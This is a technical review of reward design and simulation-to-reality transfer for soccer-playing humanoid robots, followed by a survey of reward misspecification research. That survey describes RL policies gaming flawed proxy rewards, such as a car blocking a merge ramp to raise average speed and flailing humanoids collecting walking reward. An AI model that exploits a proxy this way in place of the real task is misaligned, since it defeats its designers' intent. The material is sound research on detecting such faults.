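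Training wore down the robot. Later tests of the same policies gave lower scores, and Fidelman and Stone say the robot's deterioration was the most likely cause. The robot failed after two more rounds. Researchers also trained single skills on wheeled robots, work that *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites as a forerunner. A humanoid's neural network has far more than four numbers to adjust. The Tsinghua kicking policy trained for about a day in 16,384 simulated environments at once, which no laboratory could reproduce with real robots.

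### A failed transfer with few details

*Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* is sometimes useful as a warning, but it is weaker evidence than its abstract suggests. It is a University of Toronto bachelor's thesis from April 2023, made public in December 2025. It states that the transfer to the real world was unsuccessful, but it reports no trials on a physical robot, and the transfer it describes in detail is from one simulator to another. The only explanation it gives for the failure is that the training and test settings differed greatly.

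Some of the problems already appeared in simulation. The main reward for kicking was the robot's speed towards the ball plus the ball's speed towards the goal. At 1.3 metres per second, the learned kick was four times as fast as the older hand-written one, but it made the robot fall in two of ten attempts, while the hand-written kick never did. The thesis describes the learned walking and kicking movements as not always feasible. This suggests that the objective was incomplete, which would have caused problems even if the simulator's physics had been perfect.

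### Measuring the ball

The first remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Haarnoja and colleagues had done this for the motors of their small humanoid. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Soccer Shooting Skills for Humanoid Robots*, did it for the ball, before training a Unitree G1 humanoid to shoot. They dropped a real ball and rolled it along the ground, then repeated both tests in simulation. A search program adjusted the simulated ball's friction, bounce and damping to minimize

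λ₁ Σ (h − h′)² + λ₂ Σ (d − d′)²

Here h and d are the real ball's height and distance rolled at each moment, h′ and d′ are the simulated ones, and the two λs set how much each test counts. They took separate measurements on a hard floor and a grass pitch, and used each set of values in half of the training environments.

They then tested three policies on the robot, each with 45 shots per surface from three ball positions:

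| Training | Hard floor | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| Without the measured ball | 33 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Without noise in sensing | 23 of 45 | 20 of 45 |

Measuring the ball clearly helped on grass, where it doubled the number of goals, but the six-goal difference on the hard floor could be chance. A likely reason is that, without the measurements, the simulated ball behaved more like one on a hard floor. The tests take little effort, but someone has to repeat them for each new ball or surface.

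Measurements also have to cover the contact between foot and ball. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, trained a G1 to move, dribble, trap and kick, using motion capture to locate the ball. In 20 trials of each skill on the real robot, the average error in kick direction was 10.4 degrees, compared with 4.1 in simulation. The average error in kick speed was 47 per cent of the requested speed, compared with 8 per cent in simulation, and most kicks were too fast. Neither the robot's camera nor the reward can explain the speed error, since motion capture located the ball and the same policy kicked at nearly the right speed in simulation.

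Shao and colleagues then measured the ball's *restitution*, the fraction of its speed that it keeps after a bounce. It was 0.65, well within the range of 0.45 to 0.85 used in training. The ball's deceleration while rolling was 0.10 metres per second squared, near the lower end of the simulated range of about 0.10 to 0.17. They conclude that the contact between foot and ball is the more likely cause. The simulated ball is rigid, while a real one squashes against the foot, which changes how long they touch and how much speed the ball gains.

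This inference is plausible, but they did not test it by measuring foot impacts or retraining with a softer ball. Simple mechanics supports part of it. A rolling ball's stopping distance is inversely proportional to its deceleration, so a ball leaving the foot at a given speed could roll at most 1.7 times as far in reality as in simulation. After the robot trapped a pass, the real ball travelled 1.07 metres, 3.5 times as far as the simulated ball's 0.31 metres. The difference in deceleration cannot fully explain this gap, so the real ball probably left the foot faster.

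The kicks are harder to explain by bounce alone. When a foot hits a still ball, the ball's speed is proportional to 1 + e, where e is the restitution between foot and ball. If e was 0.2 in simulation, a ball 47 per cent faster would need an e of 0.76 in reality. If e was already above 0.36 in simulation, it would have to exceed 1, meaning the impact created energy. The remaining speed could come from a longer contact, with the leg still pushing, or from a leg that swings faster than its simulated copy. Measuring the foot's speed just before impact would distinguish between these two explanations.

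### Randomizing what remains unknown

Domain randomization covers quantities that the designer has not measured or that change from day to day. Two recent humanoid projects used rather different ranges:

| What varied | G1, Shao and colleagues | T1, *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's mass | 0.38 to 0.45 kg | 0.40 to 0.45 kg |
| Ball's restitution | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0 to 1 |
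| Delay in the motors' response | 0 to 10 milliseconds | 0 to 20 milliseconds |
| Shift in the torso's centre of mass | Up to 5 cm | Up to 5 cm |

Randomizing over a wide range makes the policy cautious. Suppose a firm kick scores 90 per cent of the time on a floor with good grip and 40 per cent on a slippery one, while a gentle kick scores 70 per cent on both. A policy trained equally on the two floors learns the gentle kick, because it averages 70 per cent and the firm kick averages 65. If the real floor has good grip, the policy's scoring rate is 20 percentage points lower than it would be with the firm kick. Measuring first lets the designer narrow the range, as Kong and colleagues did by varying the ball's settings around measured values.

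Randomization also varies only what the simulator can represent. A simulated rigid ball can't squash, whatever its mass or bounce. This is why the G1's kicks could go wrong even though the real ball's measured mass and bounce were within the training ranges.

Some variations in the simulation serve more to teach a behaviour than to represent uncertainty about the real world. Shao and colleagues made the simulated ball lose spin, slowing a freely spinning ball by about a third in one second, so that the robot would have to touch it repeatedly while dribbling, even without a bonus for touches. The Tsinghua researchers sometimes moved the ball to another part of the field without warning, as an opponent or referee might, so that their robot would practise finding it again.

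### Noise and delay in what the robot sees

A policy that trains with the ball's exact position can learn a kick that only works with such information. For *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, the researchers recorded about an hour of a real T1 watching a ball while motion capture measured the true positions. The typical error grew with distance, and they modelled it as

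error = 0.124 × (distance to the ball) + 0.149 metres

This gives 27 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre and 77 centimetres at 5 metres. The simulated camera also had a delay of about 116 milliseconds, updated 25 times a second, and missed the ball one time in ten even when it was in view. During the delay, a ball rolling at 1 metre per second moves nearly 12 centimetres, about half the length of the inside edge of the robot's foot.

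The policy received the last second of observations, and during training it also had to estimate the ball's true position from them. This reduced the error in the position estimate just before a kick from 34 to 19 centimetres. When the researchers instead trained the estimator on a finished policy, its estimates were no better than the raw camera's. The policy evidently kept the necessary information only when training required it. If the ball disappeared from view for up to 0.3 seconds, the simulated robot still kicked it more than 90 per cent of the time, but for longer gaps it missed about 40 per cent of the time.

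Kong and colleagues' robot tests show how much such noise can matter. Leaving it out of training reduced the number of goals by 16 in 45 attempts on each surface. Leaving out the measured ball reduced it by 6 on the hard floor and 18 on grass. The physics problem therefore depended on the surface much more than the perception problem did.

In *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025) first trained a "teacher" policy for the T1 robot using exact positions, then trained a "student" to copy it using noisy ones. In simulation, the teacher scored on 81.1 per cent of attempts and the student on only 52.3 per cent. Further reinforcement learning with the noisy positions raised the student's rate to 79.5 per cent. Copying was probably not enough because the teacher was always given the ball's position and so never had to look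 for it. This approach adds two training stages, the copying and the further reinforcement learning.

To train its small OP3 humanoid to play using vision, DeepMind simulated the robot's camera images. *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes four realistic models of the pitch and surrounding room, with different lighting and furniture, each built from 250 to 300 photographs. The simulator drew the ball and the opponent over these scenes. The policy received images of only 40 by 30 pixels, and its memory let it keep track of a ball that was out of view.

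The reward was the same as in the earlier one-against-one system and included nothing for watching the ball. The robot still learned to turn and search for the ball, then follow it with its head, because it could not score otherwise. The method requires a lot of computation, with 64 graphics processors generating the images, and new photographs for each setting.

The researchers used nearly the same scoring test as Haarnoja and colleagues, against a motionless opponent:

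| Information the policy receives | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Its own camera image | 86% | 40% |
| True positions | 82% | 58% |

The player given true positions also did worse on the robot, so perception cannot explain the whole drop. The researchers attribute the drop to effects that are hard to simulate, such as sensor noise and the state of the battery and joints. They add that motion blur and changing light cause further problems for the camera. The vision-based player made only 20 real attempts, and the 18-point gap between the two players is 1.4 standard errors, which is suggestive at most.

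The comparison has another weakness. The researchers report 20 real attempts, but a scoring rate of 58 per cent is impossible with 20 attempts. The rate matches the 29 goals in 50 attempts that Haarnoja and colleagues reported for a 10-second time limit, while the new test allowed 12 seconds. If DeepMind reused the older result, the player with true positions would probably have scored more often in the new test, and relying on the camera would reduce scoring by more than the table suggests.

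### Limiting damaging movements

A designer can also penalize movements that strain the robot. The reward that Xu and colleagues used has 18 such regularization terms, including ones for torque, power, acceleration, slipping feet and sudden changes in commands. In the kicking stage, the main task term is 4 times the ball's speed towards the goal. They capped the speed counted in this term at 6 metres per second so that the robot could not exploit the reward with extremely hard kicks.

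With fixed weights, the penalties had too little effect at the moment of the kick. If a violent swing makes the ball roll 1 metre per second faster for one second, it earns up to 200 extra points at 50 steps a second. Only a huge penalty would prevent such a swing, and a penalty that large could penalize ordinary walking too heavily. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the penalties with a limit on total strain, which at any step should not exceed 1.5 times the average for walking, however much reward a harder kick would bring.

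| Method in simulation | Attempts scored | Energy use near the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on strain | 79.5% | 109 joules per second |
| Fixed penalties | 64.8% | 256 joules per second |
| Fixed penalties, 1.5 times as large | 43.4% | 186 joules per second |

Larger penalties saved energy but led to many fewer goals, while the limit did better on both. However, the ball moved about a quarter slower with the limit than with the smaller fixed penalties. The training method also enforces the limit only approximately, so a robot could still be damaged.

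This reward also lacks a term for scoring a goal, a fault unrelated to transfer. A fast shot that passes just outside the post therefore earns about as much as one that goes in. In most positions, though, aiming at the centre of the goal is a good enough substitute for the missing term.

The Tsinghua researchers handled the same conflict differently. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* lists 17 reward terms and presents two as potential-based: one for getting closer to the ball and one for moving the ball closer to the goal. One critic estimates the return from these two terms and from goals, and another estimates the return from all the other terms. Training then rescales each critic's estimate of how much better an action was than expected, and gives the first critic's estimate twice the weight of the second's. This stops rare, large goal rewards from making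 the small penalties negligible.

The rescaling makes the reward harder for a designer to check. If goal returns vary four times as much late in training as they did early on, each point of goal reward counts a quarter as much against a given penalty. The policy is then not maximizing any single fixed reward, so the proof for potential-based shaping does not strictly apply. Ng's comparison with a hand-written player also becomes harder to interpret, because there is no single total return for ranking the two players.

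### Imitating people

Each penalty discourages one fault in the robot's movement, while recordings of people can provide a whole pattern to imitate. In *adversarial motion priors*, or AMP, a second neural network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded human ones, and the robot is rewarded for movements that this network classifies as human. The Tsinghua researchers used recordings of only 76 seconds of walking and 30 seconds of kicking with the inside of the foot. The robot could still develop new movements, such as pivoting on one foot and hooking the ball towards a goal behind it.

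Imitation reduced but did not eliminate the need for other style rewards. The reward function still includes penalties for collisions, abrupt commands and feet too close together. It also rewards sideways movement of the foot when it touches the ball and penalizes forward movement, which encourages kicks with the inside of the foot.

Kong and colleagues suspected that a robot learning to imitate, find the ball and aim all at once would receive conflicting rewards. They therefore trained in two stages. The robot first learned to reproduce 13 recorded human kicks with the ball where the human had kicked it. Then they moved the ball around, kept most of the imitation reward and added five task rewards:

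| Task reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Being close to the ball | 1 |
| First touch with the correct foot | 50 |
| Sideways swing of that foot at contact | 50 |
| Ball moving towards the goal | 30 |
| Speed of the ball | 10 |

These terms avoid two of the earlier problems. The robot earns the touch reward only once, so it gains nothing by tapping the ball again. The reward for being close to the ball stays fixed after the first valid touch. Otherwise, kicking the ball 5 metres away would cut that reward from nearly 1 to about 0.2 per step, and carrying the ball would seem more rewarding than shooting, as it did for Bansal and colleagues' kicker.

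Kong and colleagues compared several training methods in simulation, using the same number of training rounds for each method and 5,000 shots for each policy. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, rated from 0 to 10 how human the movements looked.

| Training | Shots scored | Looks human |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 25% | 2.0 |
| AMP | 54% | 4.0 |
| Imitation and task rewards together from the start | 72% | 6.0 |
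| Existing motion-tracking method first, then the task | 76% | 7.5 |
| Two stages, without the five task rewards | 4% | 8.5 |
| Two stages, full method | 99.7% | 8.0 |

The 4 per cent result shows that imitating a human kick convincingly is of little use unless the robot adapts it to the ball. The gap between 72 and 99.7 per cent is best explained by one-stage training failing to find a much better policy that was available, assuming it used the same final reward, as the comparison implies. Using two stages mainly helped training reach that policy, and did less to change which policy the reward favoured. It also requires more preparation, because someone has to record suitable kicks, adapt them to the robot's proportions and mark which foot strikes the ball.

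Shao and colleagues made imitation part of the robot's controls instead of its reward. They trained a network on about 2.5 hours of human soccer movements, then froze it. The soccer policy adjusts a compact code instead of commanding the joints directly, and the frozen network turns that code into a human-like movement suited to the robot's current pose. Random exploration therefore produces variations on human movement from the beginning, whereas random joint commands mostly make the robot fall.

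Human recordings helped most with dribbling. The simulated robot dribbled successfully 90 per cent of the time with them, and never with the same task reward alone. The full system was weaker at trapping. It stopped 83 per cent of passes, compared with 95 per cent without recordings, because it tended to block fast passes with an outstretched leg and let the ball bounce away. Shao and colleagues also trained a version with the same frozen network but without starting some episodes from the robot and ball positions in which another skill had ended. That version trapped 98 per cent of passes, so the weakness came with the varied starts and was not caused by imitation. The varied starts did, however, raise the simulated robot's success rate when kicking balls a medium distance away from 34 to 87 per cent.

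### Programmed strategy around the learned skill

The last remedy is to use the learned policy only where it works well. An early example is the Aibo, which used four learned numbers in a hand-written routine. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* describes how the Tsinghua Hephaestus team did this in 2025 matches. A behaviour tree handles the rules, assigns roles and chooses one robot as the main attacker. Only that robot may switch to the learned kick, and only when the ball is near and the space in front is clear enough to avoid an illegal collision. It returns to an ordinary walking controller when the ball moves out of range or a time limit expires. The other robots use the walking controller to position themselves, block or pass.

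The team won two competitions that year and scored 76 goals to 11, but this record is weak evidence about the kick alone because it reflects the whole system. In a direct test starting 1.5 metres from the ball, the learned policy reached and kicked the ball in about 1.5 seconds, regardless of the kick's direction. A rule-based strategy from the runner-up team at RoboCup took about 2 seconds for a forward kick and 5 for a kick behind the robot, because it had to walk around the ball and line itself up first.

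The division also limits what the robot can learn. The policy observes the ball and the goal but no other players, so it cannot keep the ball away from an approaching defender or judge when a pass would be better. People must choose the switching distances, and a robot near a switching distance may start a kick it should have left to a teammate. Researchers have also tried cooperative play with learned skills on four-legged robots. Xu and colleagues note that these robots are more stable than humanoids, which makes balance and perception easier.

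### How close the robots came to their simulations

The main results for humanoids are hard to rank because nearly every team used a different test in simulation and on the robot.

| Study and robot | Simulation | Real robot | Main difference between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, OP3 | 86% of 250 attempts | 40% of 20 | None intended |
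| *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, T1 | About 90% near the goal | 80 to 90% in front positions, 60 to 70% further back | 10 real attempts per position |
| Xu and colleagues, T1 | 79.5% of 4,050 | 10 of 15 | Smaller real field, fewer ball positions |
| Kong and colleagues, G1 | 99.7% of 5,000 | 75 of 90 | Real balls at three nearby positions |

The scoring rate from Xu and colleagues' 10 goals in 15 attempts has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so it is compatible with either no loss or a large one. The G1 result is firmer. Kong and colleagues trained the policy in one physics simulator and measured the 99.7 per cent in another, so the policy did not depend on the quirks of a single simulator. It still missed one real shot in six, even though the real balls were closer to the robot than many of the simulated ones. Agreement between two simulators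 is therefore a useful early check but cannot replace tests on the robot.

A lenient definition of success can also hide a transfer problem. Shao and colleagues report that their robot's kicks succeeded in 82.5 per cent of real trials on average, only 3 percentage points below the rate in simulation. But a simulated kick had to have the right speed and direction and leave the robot standing, while a real kick only had to go in the right direction. The success rate therefore hardly fell even though the average error in speed rose to 47 per cent.

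### Part of the objective or a patch?

Penalties that help a policy transfer to a real robot can be seen as part of what the designer wants or as corrections for an inaccurate simulator. The argument for the first view is that a real robot can break, overheat and drain its battery, and a reward based only on goals doesn't account for these problems. For example, Shao and colleagues penalize hard landings, starting at a force of 300 newtons on a foot. A designer with a perfect simulator would still want that penalty and the OP3's penalty for knee torque.

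The argument for the second view starts with reward terms that have no value in themselves, such as the OP3's reward for an upright torso and the T1's penalties for looking away from the ball. When the Tsinghua researchers removed the T1's penalties, the robot still followed the ball and kicked it, though it no longer kept the ball as close to the centre of its view. They still used the penalties because a centred ball is easier to track reliably on a real robot. DeepMind's vision-based player learned to watch the ball without any such term. If the simulated camera reproduced every real failure, keeping the ball centred would already lead to more goals, and the extra penalties would be redundant.

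Many terms fit both descriptions. A penalty for abrupt commands protects the motors, and it also keeps the robot away from fast, jerky contacts, which simulators tend to get wrong. In the example of the wild kicks, a penalty worth 1 metre per second would reduce the best of a thousand from 4.6 to 3.6, and training would choose the careful kick again. The designer penalises wild kicks because there is good reason to distrust the simulator's results for them, not because they are bad in themselves. This is sensible when the simulator has a known error that nobody knows how to correct. The penalty also rules out any wild kick that really would have been better, so it is worth removing once the simulator improves.

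To test whether a reward term is a patch for flaws in the simulator, researchers can improve the simulator, retrain without the term and compare the two policies on the robot. If the new policy scores as often and does no more damage, the term was a patch. Telling a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 70 at two standard errors requires about 150 attempts with each policy, more than the 90 shots per policy in Kong and colleagues' study, the largest of these robot tests.

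## Reward checks and evidence from outside soccer

Comparing two policies on a real robot can take hundreds of attempts, but a designer can find some faults in a reward with pencil and paper. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out eight checks and applied them to 19 published papers on learning to drive. A reward that fails any of the top four checks in this table is faulty. Failing one of the others is only a warning sign.

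| Check | What the designer looks for | Soccer example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to do the task, without a guarantee like that of a potential | A bonus for every touch of the ball |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that the reward ranks differently from people | Idling beside the ball earns more than scoring |
| Risk tolerance | The chance of failure at which acting is worth no more than doing nothing | The OP3 gains by trying to run only if it falls less than about 10 per cent of the time |
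| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that raises its return | Kicking the ball out to lure the goalkeeper away |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward ignores | Broken knee gears |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that partly measure the same outcome | Separate rewards for the ball's speed and its movement towards the goal |
| Trial and error | Weights tuned until one learner performs well | Raising a bonus until PPO scores more |
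| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or ending rule | Hausknecht and Stone's distance terms, which have no stated unit |

Thirteen of the 19 driving papers clearly shaped their rewards, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane or steering straight. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the 13 closely and found that none separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed a guarantee. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping is partly subjective. The practice has continued. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists distance from the lane centre among the most common reward terms, along with collisions and speed.

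To check whether rewards rank outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the crashing car the higher total.

They then calculated how much risk each reward tolerates. If p is the chance of completing the trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

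G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crashed)

Here G is the undiscounted return. If p is 0.99 for a trip of 1 kilometre, the car makes 99 full trips for each half-trip that ends in a crash, or 99.5 kilometres per crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards gave driving a higher expected return than parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

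Designers have some reason to penalize crashes lightly, because a heavy penalty can teach a beginner not to drive, just as the penalty for falling taught OP3 players to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves. Haarnoja and colleagues did something like the first with the OP3, which learned to walk and score before it faced the full penalty.

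### Ranking three attacks

The same arithmetic works for a simple soccer reward. Suppose an attacker starts 20 steps from the ball, in an episode of at most 300 steps. A goal adds 1 to the reward and ends the episode, each step spent moving subtracts 0.004, and each step with the ball adds a bonus b. In the first trajectory, the attacker runs to the ball, dribbles for 40 steps and scores. In the second, it runs to the ball and dribbles in circles for the remaining 280 steps. In the third, it stands still throughout. A coach would probably rank them in that order, from best to worst.

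| Trajectory | Return with b = 0.01 | Return with b = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| Score quickly | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Keep the ball forever | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

Only the smaller bonus passes the test, but passing with three trajectories does not make a reward safe. With b at 0.006, an attacker that dribbles in circles and scores on the last step earns 1.48, more than the one that scores quickly.

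No other value of b would solve this. Keeping the ball is worth more than standing still only if each step with the ball gives a positive net reward, and then each step of delay before a goal adds reward too. Discounting can hide the problem. With γ = 0.99, delaying a goal by one step loses about 0.01 and gains only 0.002, so all four trajectories are ranked correctly. The fault can reappear if the designer later raises γ to make the attacker plan further ahead.

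The risk check shows another problem at b = 0.006. If the attacker loses the ball after dribbling for 40 steps, its bonuses and movement penalties cancel, leaving a total reward of 0. An attack that succeeds with probability p therefore has an expected reward of p, while keeping the ball forever earns 0.48. Unless the attacker scores from more than 48% of its attacks, it gets more reward by never shooting.

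A designer can also test the shaping terms separately from the task reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that a shaping reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every possible task reward only if all policies are equally good under the shaping reward alone. In the example, the bonus alone gives the three trajectories 40b, 280b and 0, so it fails this test. With a potential, every policy should have the same expected discounted total from the same starting positions. Comparing these totals for a few very different hand-written players would therefore also reveal a missing γ or a potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode.

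Researchers have automated parts of this work. CARD, a method described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), saves trajectories from earlier training and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's rankings agree with a person's preferences. Good test cases are not always obvious. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program searched for situations that would expose a bad driving reward, and one of the most useful was a nearly empty road on which the car crashed.

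### What experts do when they tune a reward

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice with a simple grid game. The game lasts 200 steps, and the agent scores a point for each step on which it is not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and can drink only at the water. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

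Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards, and agreement ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Part of the disagreement is due to chance, since each score averages only ten training runs.

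Agents trained with one reward stayed fed for an average of 46 steps per episode under the DDQN algorithm, but for almost none under A2C. Extreme differences usually shrink on retesting, but this one was still large in 30 more runs, with averages of about 28 and 3.

The checkpoint reward in Google Research Football likewise helped some algorithms much more than others. So if designers tune a reward for one version of an algorithm, an ablation that removes part of the algorithm may hurt performance only because the reward no longer suits what remains.

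Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for the game. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for being fed, yet 97 per cent of participants added shaping. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water.

One participant ranked the four conditions by how good they seemed. Being fed and not thirsty got 1, being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, being fed but thirsty got −0.35, and being hungry and thirsty got −1. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. If the food is nine steps away, the agent becomes thirsty before it arrives about 61 per cent of the time, and it gets −1 per step while walking back hungry and thirsty. Most participants rated conditions this way, and only 30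 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. A bonus for touching the ball comes from the same mistake, because it adds up with every touch even though a thousand touches are not a thousand times as good as one.

The evidence that people overfit their rewards is weaker. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. But their task was to get the best result from an algorithm they chose, so submitting a reward that did worse with another algorithm was not necessarily a mistake.

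### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A *proxy* is a reward that a learner maximizes in place of the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

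In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If the robot can act at random, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward.

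Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or value them all equally. The argument is simplest for players that may pick a style at random before each match:

| Player | Goals | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Best under both rewards | 1 | 2 |
| Worst under both rewards | 0 | 0 |
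| Player X | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Plays like the best in 70% of matches, like the worst in the rest | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The mixed player scores more goals than X but gets a lower proxy reward, so the rewards are hackable. Such a mixture exists unless X is at the same point on both scales, which in this example would require a proxy value of 1.2. If every player is at the same point on both scales, the two rewards rank all players identically.

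*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies in a given environment identically only if they differ by some combination of three changes: potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. Together, the two results mean that a shaping reward that cannot be reduced to these changes will rank some pair of policies wrongly, unless it makes all policies equally good.

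A hackable reward is often harmless, though. Suppose a penalty taker gets 0.1 for touching the ball and 1 for a goal. A player that always shoots wide earns 0.1 per penalty. Another leaves the ball alone in 99 per cent of penalties and scores from 80 per cent of the rest, so it averages 0.009. The reward ranks the first player higher even though the second scores more goals, but the best policy is still to shoot as well as possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues more generally that hackability does not show whether training will produce a good or bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse at the real task than some baseline policy. In soccer, the baseline could be a competent hand-written player.

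The theory is also less strict when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy then exists, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result. A coach choosing among ten fixed tactics could therefore have a safe proxy that differs from goals. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility result for learning in an inaccurate model of the environment, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies. So a designer cannot assume that choosing from a short list of policies makes an inaccurate simulator safe.

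### Stronger learners and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for simulated traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained policies of different sizes on each. Five of the nine proxies led to worse results on the true reward, and in four of those five the behaviour changed abruptly as the neural networks grew. In some tasks, longer training, finer control or better observations could also lower the true reward.

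In one traffic task, the program controlled a car joining a highway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic would not have to slow down. If nine cars travel at 30 metres per second and one is stationary, the average is 27. If all ten travel at 25 after the merge, the average is only 25, although every car reaches its destination.

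A search failure can therefore hide a fault in the reward. An attacker trained with a badly chosen touch bonus may score normally because training never discovers that tapping the ball repeatedly collects the bonus. A better algorithm may discover this, so a designer has good reason to repeat the checks after changing the algorithm, even if the reward is the same.

Later research does not support a general rule that true performance first rises and then falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing among a model's outputs with an imperfect proxy. Depending on the conditions, stronger selection can improve true quality steadily, reduce it from the start, or reduce it and then improve it. The effect depends on whether the proxy's errors favour bad behaviour, so a proxy that overrates every policy by the same amount does no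 harm.

The ramp is also the closest parallel to soccer's problem of dividing rewards within a team, but the cause is different. Pan and colleagues' proxy was an average over the whole group, and it harmed one driver because the average hid that driver's delay. Individual rewards could also leave that driver waiting. Suppose that letting the car in delays five highway drivers by 2 seconds each and saves the waiting driver 60 seconds. The group saves 50 seconds overall, but a highway driver rewarded only for its own journey time loses by giving way. A soccer player faces the same problem when choosing whether to pass or shoot, but this traffic example is hypothetical and isn't evidence that trained cars behave this way.

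### Walking, handling objects and driving

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy on it and uses the results to improve the reward. Nine of 67 learned humanoid policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward for tasks such as walking and crawling. Human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally, and some of the robots flailed wildly.

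The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. This works like Ng's test in reverse. If an obviously bad hand-written policy earns a high return, the reward is flawed, regardless of the learning algorithm. Only two people, both co-authors, rated the videos, but most people would agree that rocking in place is not walking.

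The same study trained a simulated care robot to scratch a patient's arm. The policy scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The reward omitted an important factor, as did the reward for goals that led the OP3 to break its knees.

Total reward can also be misleading when a designer changes the reward weights. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot had to walk at a commanded velocity. Larger weights on following the command raised the total reward to 174.1 but made the robot follow the command less accurately. The total rose partly because the same tracking accuracy now added more reward. A designer who compares different weights therefore needs a fixed measure, such as velocity error for the walking robot or goal difference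 in soccer.

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the reward weights while a robot learns, reducing the weight on performance relative to the penalties as the robot approaches a safety limit. With this method, a real four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling. In soccer, fixed penalties had forced a choice between discouraging dangerous kicks and discouraging movement altogether, and adjusting the balance during learning may ease that conflict. The result may not carry over to humanoids, which are much less stable. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that the rule for deciding when a robot moves on to harder tasks is also a proxy and, like the reward, can measure the wrong thing.

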